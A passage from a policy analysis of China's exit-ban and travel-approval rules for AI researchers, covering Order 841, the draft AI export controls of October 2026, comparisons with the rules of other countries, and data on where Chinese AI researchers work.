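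| Order 841, Article 4, third paragraph | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | A breach of export-control, technology-trade or other rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | No limit given |

The technology clause, in Article 4's third paragraph, applies only when someone has broken the rules and the violation may endanger technological security. Suppose Lin flies to Singapore and explains a controlled training method to her hosts without the export licence her company needed. After her return, the commerce ministry could find that she had broken the rules, judge that the disclosure may endanger technological security, and stop her from leaving again. Before the trip, she has broken no rule, so the clause does not apply to her.

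This makes it poorly suited to preventing a first leak. Officials could use it before a first trip only if Lin had already broken a rule from inside China, which is possible. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access or a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology across the border, so Lin might break a rule by making a video call from Hangzhou.

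The clause is also broad. It covers violations of export-control, technology-trade "and other" rules, and Article 4 does not list the others. It does not require a court or agency to have punished the violation first, whereas the paragraph on document fraud applies only to people who have received administrative detention. The commerce ministry could apparently decide by itself both that Lin had broken a rule and that she should stay in China.

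Because the technology clause sets no time limit, an engineer who breaks an export rule could face a longer ban than someone who commits a crime against national security while abroad, for whom Order 841 sets a maximum of three years. Perhaps the drafters saw the clause as protection against a continuing danger, with the ban ending when the danger does. Article 65 of the exit law would support that reading, but the engineer would still not know in advance when the ban would end.

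Order 841 also puts people at risk if they disguise the purpose of a trip. Under Article 3, immigration officers can question travellers about their reasons for leaving, ask for documents and electronic data, and stop those who make false statements. If Lin told an officer that she was going on holiday when she was going to meet investors, the officer could stop her for lying, even if the meeting was legal.

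Companies may respond by controlling trips themselves. *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示* (Chen, Duan and Xie, 2026), another commentary from Han Kun, recommends that companies review technical employees' trips in advance as part of their export-control procedures. Song and Guan suggest stricter checks for core technical staff than for people on routine business, with written records and clear limits on what each traveller may disclose. They list AI among the fields needing particular attention.

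At a company that took this advice, Lin might have to send her slides to a compliance officer and wait for an answer. To her, this would feel much like the approval requirement, but her employer would have created the rule. The officer would check whether the slides contained controlled technology, so a holiday would not normally need review.

### Notice, secrecy and remedies

Article 6 of Order 841 requires the authority that decides on an exit ban to give the person the facts, reasons, legal basis and available remedies in writing. The two older laws, the exit law and the Anti-Espionage Law, don't require officials to tell a citizen about a ban. Article 6 applies to anyone lawfully barred from leaving, so it should also cover decisions under those laws.

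However, the authority may withhold notice where giving it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. This exception could easily deprive AI researchers of the rule's protection. A ministry that bars Lin under Article 12(5) has already decided that she may endanger national security, so it would need little more to argue that explaining the decision could also endanger it.

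Song and Guan describe the written notice as coming before the restriction, but Article 6 does not specify the order. It requires the authority to notify immigration officers promptly. Those officers then tell the traveller only what the authority has given them to pass on, so even a person entitled to reasons might first hear them at the airport.

A 2019 notice to courts in Shandong, an eastern province, describes how courts passed exit bans to border authorities at that time. The court filled in a form with the person's name, identity number and main "problem", the legal basis for the ban, and a script for the border officer. The model script included the case, the legal provision and a contact at the court. If the court could not issue a written decision because of secrecy, it still had to give a clear oral explanation.

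Most entries in the border system lasted no more than three months at a time. The limit was six months for unfinished civil cases and unpaid taxes, and a year for suspects in major national security crimes. Courts could renew an entry with another form, and the notice set no maximum number of renewals. If similar periods still apply, officials must keep renewing even a ban with no legal end date. Each renewal gives them a chance to reconsider the ban, though they may renew it without doing so.

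The form came with a numbered list of problems, from espionage to unpaid wages. One code covered people with access to secrets and did not mention any suspected offence. None referred to AI staff or technology exports, but a final category covered any other ground in law. In a system like this, officials who want border officers to stop Lin could therefore use the final category if they can cite a legal provision.

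It is less clear how Lin could challenge a ban. Article 68 of the Anti-Espionage Law lets people request an official review of penalties, compulsory measures and licensing decisions within 60 days of receiving the written decision, and go to court within 15 days of receiving the result. The article does not list exit bans, and it is unclear whether one would count as a compulsory measure. Article 52 lets anyone complain to a higher state security agency or to prosecutors about abuse of power, but Lin would have to argue that the officials had acted unlawfully, which would be difficult under a test as broad as "may".

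The exit law lets foreigners seek review of measures such as detention and removal, but has no equivalent provision for citizens barred from leaving. China's general laws on administrative review and lawsuits may fill the gap. Even so, a person under a secret ban has no document to contest and, under Article 68, no written decision from which to count the 60 days.

### Whether the approval requirement has a legal basis

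No known published provision requires private AI staff to ask for permission before each trip, unless they hold state secrets. Song and Guan write in English that Order 841 "does not introduce a completely new exit-approval regime". Their Chinese version, *841 号令深度解读* (2026), rules out only a new universal approval requirement, which leaves more room for one that applies to selected people. But the order's rules on exit bans do not create such a requirement.

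The same lawyers conclude that a person's occupation or employer alone cannot justify a ban under the technology clause. The clause requires a violation, and working at DeepSeek is not one. People in classified posts do face travel controls because of their jobs, so this protection is not a general principle of Chinese law. Article 12(5) does not include it. Under that article, a ministry could decide that anyone who leads the training of a large model may endanger the country by leaving, and use the job as its main evidence.

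Article 12(5) is therefore the best candidate for a legal basis, together with Article 33 of the Anti-Espionage Law. Both could support a refusal, but neither easily supports a duty to ask for permission. Article 12 allows Lin to leave unless a department has decided that she may not, whereas the approval requirement that Bloomberg's sources described bars her from leaving until someone has agreed. If officials never answer her application, they have made no decision under Article 12(5), so she should be free to board her flight.

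A ministry could get around this by imposing a standing ban on Lin and suspending it for each approved trip. Border officers would then stop her by default. This arrangement would fit the wording of Article 12(5) better, but the ministry would have to explain why she is a danger in general but not during a week in Singapore. It could perhaps argue that the danger depends on whom she meets. No source has described such an arrangement.

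The power also belongs to departments of the State Council. If the office that handles Lin's applications is in the Hangzhou or Zhejiang government, it cannot issue a ban under Article 12(5) and would have to persuade a ministry to issue one. Article 12(6) allows further grounds only in laws and administrative regulations, so an unpublished instruction from a local office would not meet it either. Order 841 is an administrative regulation, but none of its grounds covers people who have done nothing wrong.

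These powers apply even less well to relatives. The technology clause does not cover a spouse or child who has broken no rule, so a ministry would have to rely on Article 12(5) and argue that a family holiday may endanger the country because it would make it easier for the executive to emigrate. The wording does not clearly exclude that argument, but the argument stretches it a long way. In discussing applications by public officials' relatives for foreign residence or nationality, Song and Guan write that Order 841 does not automatically extend restrictions to spouses and children. This is only indirect guidance for the families of AI executives.

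Travel advice has a somewhat clearer legal basis. Article 2 of Order 841 lets immigration officers dissuade people from visiting the most dangerous countries, after warnings about dangers such as war, crime and disease. Government departments must issue those warnings publicly, but officials gave AI executives the 2025 advice about the United States in private.

China once had a general approval requirement, which gave applicants more protection than anything reported for AI staff. Under the 1985 law, people leaving for private reasons applied to the local police, who could refuse only on listed grounds. The implementing rules, as revised in 1994, gave the police 30 days to decide, or 60 in remote areas. Applicants who heard nothing could demand a reply, and those who thought a refusal unlawful could appeal to the next level of the police. The current law formally ended that system in 2013.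 If Bloomberg's sources are right, selected AI staff now need approval again, with no known deadline for a decision or right of appeal.

The requirement most plausibly depends on the power to ban people from leaving, rather than on any legal duty to apply for approval. Suppose Lin ignores it and books a flight. She can still leave if no authority has issued a ban. But if her manager mentions the trip to an official the day before, a ministry could decide under Article 12(5) that she may not leave and notify border officials. She would then be banned from leaving at all, whereas if she had applied, she might have been refused only this trip. Most people in her position would apply, whatever a lawyer told them about the requirement's legal basis.

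### How news reports described Order 841

Several reports on 15 September made the technology clause sound as if it applied to anyone the authorities consider a threat. The Express Tribune's *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect* (2026), a Reuters story, opens by saying the rules bar citizens "deemed a potential threat to national technology security". The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), from AFP, likewise refers to people deemed to endanger industrial or technological security. Neither opening mentions that the clause applies only to people who have broken a rule.

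Reuters adds the condition a few paragraphs later, explaining that the rules target violations of export controls or technology-trade rules. The Associated Press story on ABC News states it from the start. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* says the bans apply to people "suspected of" violations. Article 4 does not use the word "suspected", but it may be accurate in practice, because the clause does not specify how officials must establish a violation.

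CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, made a related mistake in a note of 7 August. It said Article 4 gives a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever there is a risk to national security, even if no one has broken export-control or similar rules. However, its own Japanese translation of the technology clause includes the requirement for a violation. The wider power exists, but it comes from Article 12(5) and is 13 years old.

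These reports were therefore wrong about Order 841 but roughly right about what Chinese authorities can do. It would also be wrong to conclude from the correction that only rule-breakers risk an exit ban. Ning Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a note from the law firm DLA Piper, more carefully describes the order as expanding the circumstances in which officials may prohibit citizens from leaving.

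Official accounts also varied in what they mentioned. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), the English announcement on the government's website, mentions "restrictive measures" but not the technology clause. In the state-run China Daily article *New rules to cut overseas travel risks*, Yang (2026) writes that the rules "tighten restrictions on certain departures and arrivals". In the official questions and answers, available in machine translation on the brokerage site Webull, the government lists illegal technology transfers by people who have left the country among its reasons for strengthening exit management.

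### Public alarm and the official reply

The order worried many people who had no connection with AI. Miles Zheng, a Beijing resident whom the Globe and Mail interviewed in August, did not panic until social media filled with warnings about 15 September. The newspaper also reported alarm among foreign businesses. Most of these people had little to fear from the technology clause, but because the rule allows secret decisions, it is hard for anyone to be sure.

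Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of the Taiwanese government council that handles China policy, said the rules "legalise" border controls that previously had no legal foundation and give enforcement agencies more discretion. He was especially concerned about Taiwanese technology workers. His government has political reasons to warn its citizens about China, and his first claim is too sweeping, because Article 12(5) already allowed exit bans on security grounds. His point about discretion is stronger, because officials can now choose between a broad old power and a new one with its own undefined terms, such as "industrial security".

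Exit bans were already common. The China Project's *Should you be frightened by China's revision to the anti-espionage law?* (2023) cites an estimate by the rights group Safeguard Defenders that at least tens of thousands of people in China are under one at any time. No transparent official data exist to check it against. The article adds that many bans violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to leave any country. The estimate predates Order 841 and covers all kinds of exit bans, so it is a poor guide to how many concern technology.

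The National Immigration Administration replied to the criticism on the day the rules took effect. It said that the order imposes no additional controls on ordinary citizens and does not affect tourism, family visits, study or business abroad (Global Times, *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*, 2026). China's internet regulator had posted a similar reassurance the week before. Spokespeople for China's Taiwan Affairs Office said that people from Taiwan need not worry and that the rules would protect their rights.

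The reply describes the technology clause mostly fairly. An unnamed professor at China People's Police University told Global Times that the clause applies only when there is both a violation and a possible danger, which matches the text. The newspaper also had reason to object to Reuters' opening sentence. But neither the administration nor the professor, as quoted, discussed Article 12(5), which can apply to a tourist who has committed no violation.

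The reply is not a denial of Bloomberg's May story either. The administration was answering questions about Order 841. Its statement that the order does not affect family visits could still be true even if selected AI staff need permission for such visits under a separate, unpublished requirement.

The professor also pointed to foreign rules. The United States can temporarily restrict someone's right to take part in export transactions, but that does not stop the person from boarding a plane. The article's closer comparison is the State Department's power to refuse a passport to an applicant whose activities abroad are causing, or are likely to cause, serious damage to national security or foreign policy. Australia has a similar rule for people the authorities reasonably suspect of conduct that could prejudice security. China is therefore not alone in restricting travel on security grounds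 without a criminal conviction, but the American test is much stricter than Article 12(5) because the damage must be serious and at least likely.

English-language news outlets appear to have reported no ban under the technology clause since 15 September 2026. Their coverage explained what the commerce ministry could now do but named nobody it had stopped from leaving. The ministry may not have used the clause yet, since it would first have to identify a violation. Or it may have used it without publicity, because Article 6 does not require the authorities to publish their decisions.

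## What knowledge travel controls can and cannot keep in the country

Refusing Lin's application keeps her in China, but her knowledge may still leave. Her company has already published some of it online, and she could explain more in a video call. Other parts would be hard to pass on even if she moved to California.

### What a researcher knows beyond the published work

Suppose Lin's company has released an open-weight model with a technical paper. Competitors can download the parameters, run the model and build on it. The paper describes the model's structure and main training stages but probably leaves out most of the work behind them.

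DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model from which it developed R1, is more detailed than most. It gives the computing time for the final training run and the amount of training text, 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). But DeepSeek did not release the text, and its cost estimate excludes earlier research and trial experiments. The R1 paper describes two failed approaches, but only briefly.

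Lin would know what kinds of text her team threw out, in what order it trained the model on the rest, and what the company plans to build next. She would also know what didn't work. If her team spent two weeks on each of ten ways to stabilise training and only the last one worked, she could save a competitor up to 18 weeks by naming it, without taking any files.

An experienced engineer's judgement is hard to pass on. When a training run starts to fail, she may recognise from the shape of a curve that the cause is a faulty chip rather than the data, but be unable to write down how she knows. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, writing that "we can know more than we can tell" (*The Tacit Dimension*, 1966).

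In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded from written sources alone. The successful laboratories had been in contact with someone who had built the laser, and talking to a go-between who only knew about it was not enough. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins described a similar case in which Western laboratories failed for about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. A group in Glasgow succeeded after working with a scientist from the Russian team.

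These cases suggest that someone who has a skill can teach it during a short working visit, even when papers cannot convey it. Zhou, the invented engineer who keeps long training runs from failing, could probably teach her method in a few days, but a vice-president who had only heard about it could not.

AI research may depend less on personal contact than building lasers does, because much of it consists of code that anyone can copy. Laboratories also work out each other's methods. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing its training method, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek is not known to have hired anyone from OpenAI to build R1, although OpenAI suspected it of training on answers from OpenAI's models.

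What a foreign company would gain from hiring Lin also depends on what it already knows. In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu studied the patents of engineers who had left American companies for foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to move with an engineer whose expertise differed from the new employer's and who worked outside that employer's core field. A leading American laboratory might learn little from Lin about running very large clusters of the best chips, but a lot about getting good results from fewer or weaker ones. The study is only a rough guide to AI, because companies often keep training methods secret instead of patenting them.

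### Eight routes out of the country

The table shows how much the approval requirement could restrict each route by which such knowledge might leave China, if officials can enforce it. It also lists a more direct measure for each route.

| Route | Effect of travel approval | More direct measure |
|---|---|---|
| Emigration | Blocks it while officials refuse every trip; otherwise delays it at most | Exit ban |
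| Hiring by a foreign company | Blocks a move abroad, but not a job inside China | Agreement not to work for competitors |
| Relocation of a team | Blocks or delays it if officials recognise the plan | Review of outbound investment |
| Sale of a company | Leaves it largely untouched | Review of foreign investment |
| Conversation on a trip | Blocks it only if officials refuse the trip | Check of what the traveller may disclose |
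| Pressure on a traveller | Blocks it only if officials refuse the trip | Advice against particular destinations |
| Remote work | Leaves it untouched | Technology export controls |
| Intrusion into systems | Leaves it untouched | Computer security |

Lin needs only one approved trip to emigrate, so the requirement stops her only if officials refuse every request or if something else, such as her family, brings her home. Delaying her departure can still protect secrets. If most of what she knows about the current model will be out of date in a year, a one-year wait protects that knowledge about as well as a permanent ban would. But her judgement would still be useful to a new employer after that year, so a government that wants to keep her talent gains much less from delay.

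A foreign company that can't bring Lin to California could hire her for an office in Beijing, if it has one. The approval requirement would not apply, because she would not leave China. Her old employer could rely on a non-compete agreement. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), by Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming, found that inventors in Michigan changed employers less often after the state made such agreements enforceable in 1985, apparently by accident. The drop was sharpest among inventors with narrow specialisms.

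The requirement is better suited to stopping a team from moving. Ten applications from one company to travel to the same city would be easy to notice, and officials might need to hold back only two or three key people to stop the move. Manus moved its core staff too early to show whether this works.

A founder can sell a company to a foreign buyer without leaving China, and the buyer can receive the code and patents electronically. The approval requirement makes the purchase less attractive, though, because the buyer usually wants the staff too and might hesitate to pay for researchers who need permission to visit its headquarters.

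Once officials approve an employee's trip, the requirement gives them no control over what she says abroad. If they refuse, they prevent only the conversations she would have had on that trip, since she can still meet foreign visitors in China.

Travel approval protects better against foreign pressure on travellers than against leaks, because a foreign government cannot detain Lin while she stays in China. A rule for a few risky countries would give the same protection with less disruption. Travel approval would not help if a foreign government pressured her through a sister who lives in Boston.

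Travel controls don't stop people from sharing knowledge online. An engineer barred from traveling could still advise a foreign company by video in the evenings or upload files to a private account. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. According to prosecutors, Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account while working for Google in California, which a ban on foreign travel would not have prevented.

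Hackers could take code, experiment records and unreleased model parameters from Lin's company without her cooperation, though they would probably struggle to copy her judgement. Travel adds one risk, because a foreign border officer might copy the contents of her laptop. Her company could avoid that by sending her with an empty one.

### Open models and restricted authors

Chinese developers give away models that cost millions of dollars to train, but Bloomberg reports that some of the researchers who build them need permission for even a short trip abroad. These policies conflict less than they seem to. A company that releases a model chooses the date and how much to explain, and it gains developers who build on its work and may later pay for its cloud services. If a researcher takes a job in California, nobody in China controls what she reveals. She may also have spent six months on the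 next model by the time competitors download the current one, so she could tell them things they can't learn from the release.

Lin would need approval even for a lecture that repeats a published paper, though refusing that trip would protect very little information. A refusal would make more sense if officials feared that she would stay abroad or that someone would detain her. The more a company publishes, the less convincing leaks become as the main reason for controlling its staff.

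Open release also lets knowledge leave China without anyone travelling. If Lin joins a Chinese competitor that publishes more than her old employer, her methods could appear in its next paper.

Chinese companies may not remain so open. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, the authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Reuters first reported those talks in July. If companies published less, their researchers' knowledge would become more valuable to competitors, and officials would have a stronger reason to restrict travel.

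### The draft export controls of October 2026

China already keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not freely export. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the July 2025 version as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). It contains a list of technologies that nobody may export and a much longer list of technologies whose export is restricted. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power.

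China's draft export restrictions would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The ban would also cover agents built for defence and critical infrastructure, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Xinhua reported that the draft would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code.

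Exporters would need permission for a wider group of models. Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, lists the conditions, any one of which is enough:

- The developer trained the model on "important data", a less sensitive class than the "core data" that would trigger a ban.
- Training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
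- The model ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The computing threshold is high, at roughly 30 times what DeepSeek used to train V3. That model used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations under the common assumption of six operations per parameter for each token. But V3 dates from December 2024, and by October 2026 several Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, had passed the parameter threshold. The ranking condition is less predictable for companies, because a model could drop out of the top ten when a foreign competitor releases a better one.

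Rong describes performance tests for agents, including breaking a job into at least 20 steps with a set accuracy and choosing correctly among 200 or more outside tools. The existing catalogue's AI entries may not have covered Manus, so the draft's new entries would fill a gap, though it is unclear whether Manus's product would have met the thresholds in 2025. The draft also covers some designs for AI and memory chips.

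#### What stays outside the controls

Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface, which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers, while the model stays with its developer. According to Xinhua, installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export, but running a small version on the user's own device would not. A company that put the model on its own cloud servers abroad could get a near-automatic licence.

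The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Xinhua reports that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for near-automatic licences, which implies that the first release of a restricted model still counts as an export. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which Rong places in the global top ten, is exempt because DeepSeek has already published its parameters, but a successor might need a licence before release. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, is not exempt because Baidu has not released it openly.

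#### The registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax

The draft's registration requirement took effect at once. Until the new catalogue is final, exporters must register before they export any listed technology, including in deals already begun. The ministries' announcement applies the requirement when someone transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign party become its owner or controller. The commerce ministry can add other cases by notice. Exporters must identify the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value.

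In its published answers to reporters, the ministry said it wanted to gauge demand for such exports and guard against risks. On paper, registration resembles a reporting duty more than an approval requirement.

DeepSeek and the Shanghai company MiniMax were the first AI developers publicly named as having registered. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, cites a 22 October post from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The post said both companies had finished registering and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to Reuters. If the post is right, registration may work as permission in practice, because a company that only had to inform the ministry would not need to obtain rights from it. Such quick registration, less than a week after the announcement,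 suggests that officials wanted to show that exports could continue.

China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) described the controls on 2 November, when they were still proposals. The public could comment until 15 November, and no final version was known by early December. The registration duty therefore appears to remain in force, while the bans and licensing rules do not yet apply.

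#### What the draft means for people

The named cases for registration don't include trips abroad or job changes. Lin could fly to Singapore with everything she knows about a restricted model without registering, as long as nobody transferred or licensed the technology. But if her company sold its technology to an American buyer, it would have to register the sale even if she never left Hangzhou. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who see such updates as necessary to prevent core technology from leaving the country. The draft serves that purpose by covering deals, and the travel requirement complements it by covering people.

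The final catalogue could still affect what Lin is allowed to say. According to Xinhua, the ministry's test for models is whether restricted technology leaves China. A detailed explanation to a foreign engineer might meet that test. Song and Guan advise companies to check for export-control problems when an employee plans to join a foreign competitor, take a long-term post abroad or do joint research after leaving. A longer catalogue would also give officials more chances to use the technology clause of Order 841, which allows exit bans only after someone has broken a rule.

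China has already written export controls that apply to individuals. A commerce ministry notice on rare-earth technology (商务部, 2025) counted Chinese citizens as exporters, along with companies and everyone inside China. Exporters needed a licence even for services not otherwise controlled if they knew the services would substantially help rare-earth mining or processing abroad. China suspended the notice for a year in November 2025. A similar rule for AI could cover Lin's evening video calls, which travel approval cannot, though officials would still have to find out about them.

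The catalogue would also be easier to contest and correct than the travel list. Companies can read its thresholds and could comment on the draft. The ministry has promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, but no similar promise is known for the people on the travel list.

### How other countries control knowledge carried by people

In the United States, a company may need a licence before it shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, even at an office in California. The Export Administration Regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to the employee's country. The rule applies to foreign citizens who are neither permanent residents nor protected refugees, but they do not need the licence to take a holiday abroad. Published information and most basic university research are exempt. If officials intend to refuse a licence, they must tell the applicant why and allow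 20 days for a reply. The applicant can appeal within 45 days of a refusal.

Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have also needed a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at certain factories in China. An American engineer can fly to Shanghai without permission, but may not be able to work in one of those factories without a licence. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule on exporting the parameters of unpublished AI models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in China's draft. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

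Taiwan's rules are the closest to the reported Chinese requirement. Under a 2022 amendment to the law on relations with mainland China, people need approval to visit the mainland if they work on "national core key technologies" with government funding above a set level. The requirement lasts for three years after they leave the job or the funding ends. Someone who goes without approval faces a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (the maximum is roughly US$300,000). Under Taiwan's general law, people can file an administrative appeal against an official decision within 30 days, and then a lawsuit.

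A Taiwanese chip engineer can therefore look up what triggers the approval requirement and when it ends, and doesn't need approval under this rule for a holiday in Thailand. Lin would need approval for the same holiday and has no published rule to consult.

South Korea relies more on contracts and courts. Illegally taking designated "national core technology" abroad is punishable by at least three years in prison. Companies with strategic technologies can also have specialists formally designated and sign agreements with them that limit moves to foreign competitors. If a company fears a leak, it can ask the government for the specialist's border records.

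An employee can contest such limits in court, but the process may be too slow to protect the employer. In February 2024 a Seoul court barred a former researcher at the memory-chip maker SK hynix from working for its American competitor Micron, and set a penalty of 10 million won for each day of violation. The researcher had left SK hynix in July 2022 under a two-year agreement not to join a competitor, so only about five months of the agreement remained when the court ruled.

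## Where Chinese AI researchers work and how the two countries compete for them

The travel approval requirement keeps Lin in China only if she would otherwise leave, and most people with her training now stay anyway. Between 2022 and 2025, China overtook the United States as the country where the most authors at a leading AI conference work. This happened before the approval requirement is known to have existed. But most Chinese researchers who moved to the United States are still there, so China can expect few of them to return.

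### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek's papers name many contributors, so outsiders can trace its staff more easily than those of most AI companies. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a free catalogue that records the institutions researchers name on their publications, to look up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. The catalogue had profiles for 211 and listed an institution for 201 of them.

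Of the 201 people, 111 had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had belonged to an American institution at some point, but only 15 of them still did in 2025. The other 41 had ties to foreign countries but none to the United States.

Most of the American stays were short. Thirty-one of the 49 people had an American link for a single year. Nineteen had started in China, gone abroad and come back, and 11 had started in the United States and ended up in China. Only seven had moved from China to the United States and stayed.

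In its June 2026 update, which covers seven papers, the Hoover Institution identified the institutions of 271 authors. Of those, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only in China, and 80 had a link to the United States. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Those who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay there, but only 13 people had been there for five years or more, too few for a firm conclusion.

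Thirty-one people are listed as authors on all seven papers. Only ten had spent their whole careers in China, a much smaller share than among all the authors. If officials choose people by their importance, as Bloomberg's sources said, those they choose may include many who already know how to live and work abroad.

Zegart and Johnston's sample can't establish their conclusion that the United States trains Chinese researchers and then fails to keep them, because it consists of people who worked on DeepSeek's models, nearly all of them in China. Suppose 100 Chinese students go to California, 90 stay there, and five of the ten who return join DeepSeek. A survey of DeepSeek's staff would include five people trained in the United States, all of whom had returned to China, and none of the 90 who stayed.

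The other main finding, that a company can build a leading model mostly with people educated in China, is much sounder. In *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, Hsiao (2026) reports that the Hoover researchers argue Washington can no longer close the talent gap through visa limits or export controls alone. Neither measure has much effect on researchers who never planned to leave China.

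The exact percentages are uncertain because the OpenAlex data behind them probably contains errors. The American institutions it linked to DeepSeek's authors include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Houston. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, took his degrees at Zhejiang University and is not known to have worked abroad, but Zegart and Johnston describe him as having moved back and forth between China and the United States, probably because OpenAlex merged him with someone of the same name.

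Catalogues can easily merge the records of different researchers whose Chinese names are spelled the same in Latin letters. In 2025 two researchers called Shunyu Yao left American AI companies, one moving from OpenAI to Tencent and the other from Anthropic to Google DeepMind. A catalogue that treated them as one person would combine their careers and add up their citations. Errors of this kind may partly explain why the DeepSeek authors with American links appear to be the most cited.

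The opposite error is also possible. Someone who earned a master's degree in Boston but published nothing there would appear never to have left China.

### Three counts at one conference

The broadest figures come from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), where university and company researchers present new work. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, sampled 675 authors of papers from the 2019 conference and did the same kind of study for 2022. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (Carnegie Endowment, 23 September 2026), extended the series to 2025. It covered 10,280 researchers, about 40% of that year's authors, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

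The 2019 figures in the table come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). The later figures come from accounts of the Carnegie count, including The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

| Conference | Authors with a first degree from China | Share of those authors working in China | All authors working in China | All authors working in the US |
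|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 37% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | 46% | 57% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025 | 57% | 69% | 41% | 34% |

Chinese universities produced a growing share of the authors, and a growing share of those graduates worked in China. In 2025 the two shares were 57% and 69%, so graduates of Chinese universities working in China made up about 39% of all authors (0.57 × 0.69). That is nearly all of the 41% who worked in China. Graduates of foreign universities made up the other one or two points. At least three-fifths of the authors in the United States must have taken their first degree abroad, because only 13% of all authors took theirs at an American university.

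American institutions came to depend more on Chinese graduates while attracting a smaller fraction of them. The same study found that these graduates' share of top researchers at American institutions rose by four percentage points, which can be reconciled with the table. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* put that share at 38% in 2022, so the new figure should be about 42%. Since American institutions accounted for 34% of all authors, Chinese graduates working at them made up about 14 of every 100 authors, down from 17 or 18 in 2022. China had also educated far more of the authors by 2025, so the proportion of its graduates working in the United States fell from roughly 38% to 25%.

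The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times story, reports the widely repeated figure that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had "made the opposite journey". This appears to compare Chinese researchers in the United States with Americans in China. Prokerala's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes it as a move from the United States to China, which could suggest that only one Chinese emigrant in 30 goes home, but the ratio doesn't measure returns.

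Other analyses show the same trend, but their numbers sometimes differ. The Economist found that 51% of the 2025 authors had started out in China, six points below the Carnegie figure for the same conference, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Tsinghua University in Beijing had educated 4% of the authors, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 1%. For 2022, Sheehan and Zhuang put the American share at 42%, while the newer count has 46%. Differences in method could therefore explain a change of a few points between two studies, but not China's rise from 11% to 41%.

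### Who stayed in the United States

The 2019 sample contained 100 researchers who had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up again in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese ones, and three were in other countries.

This is better evidence on retention than the DeepSeek study because it starts with people in the United States and tracks where they went. It also fits an earlier CSET finding that, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese citizens who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years.

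Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The other six were finishing doctorates or held temporary research posts. More than half of the company employees worked for seven of the largest American technology firms, including Google, Meta and Nvidia.

The ten who left for China were only a tenth of the group, but they were influential. Two founded start-ups, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In 2023 he started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models and is a major competitor to American AI companies.

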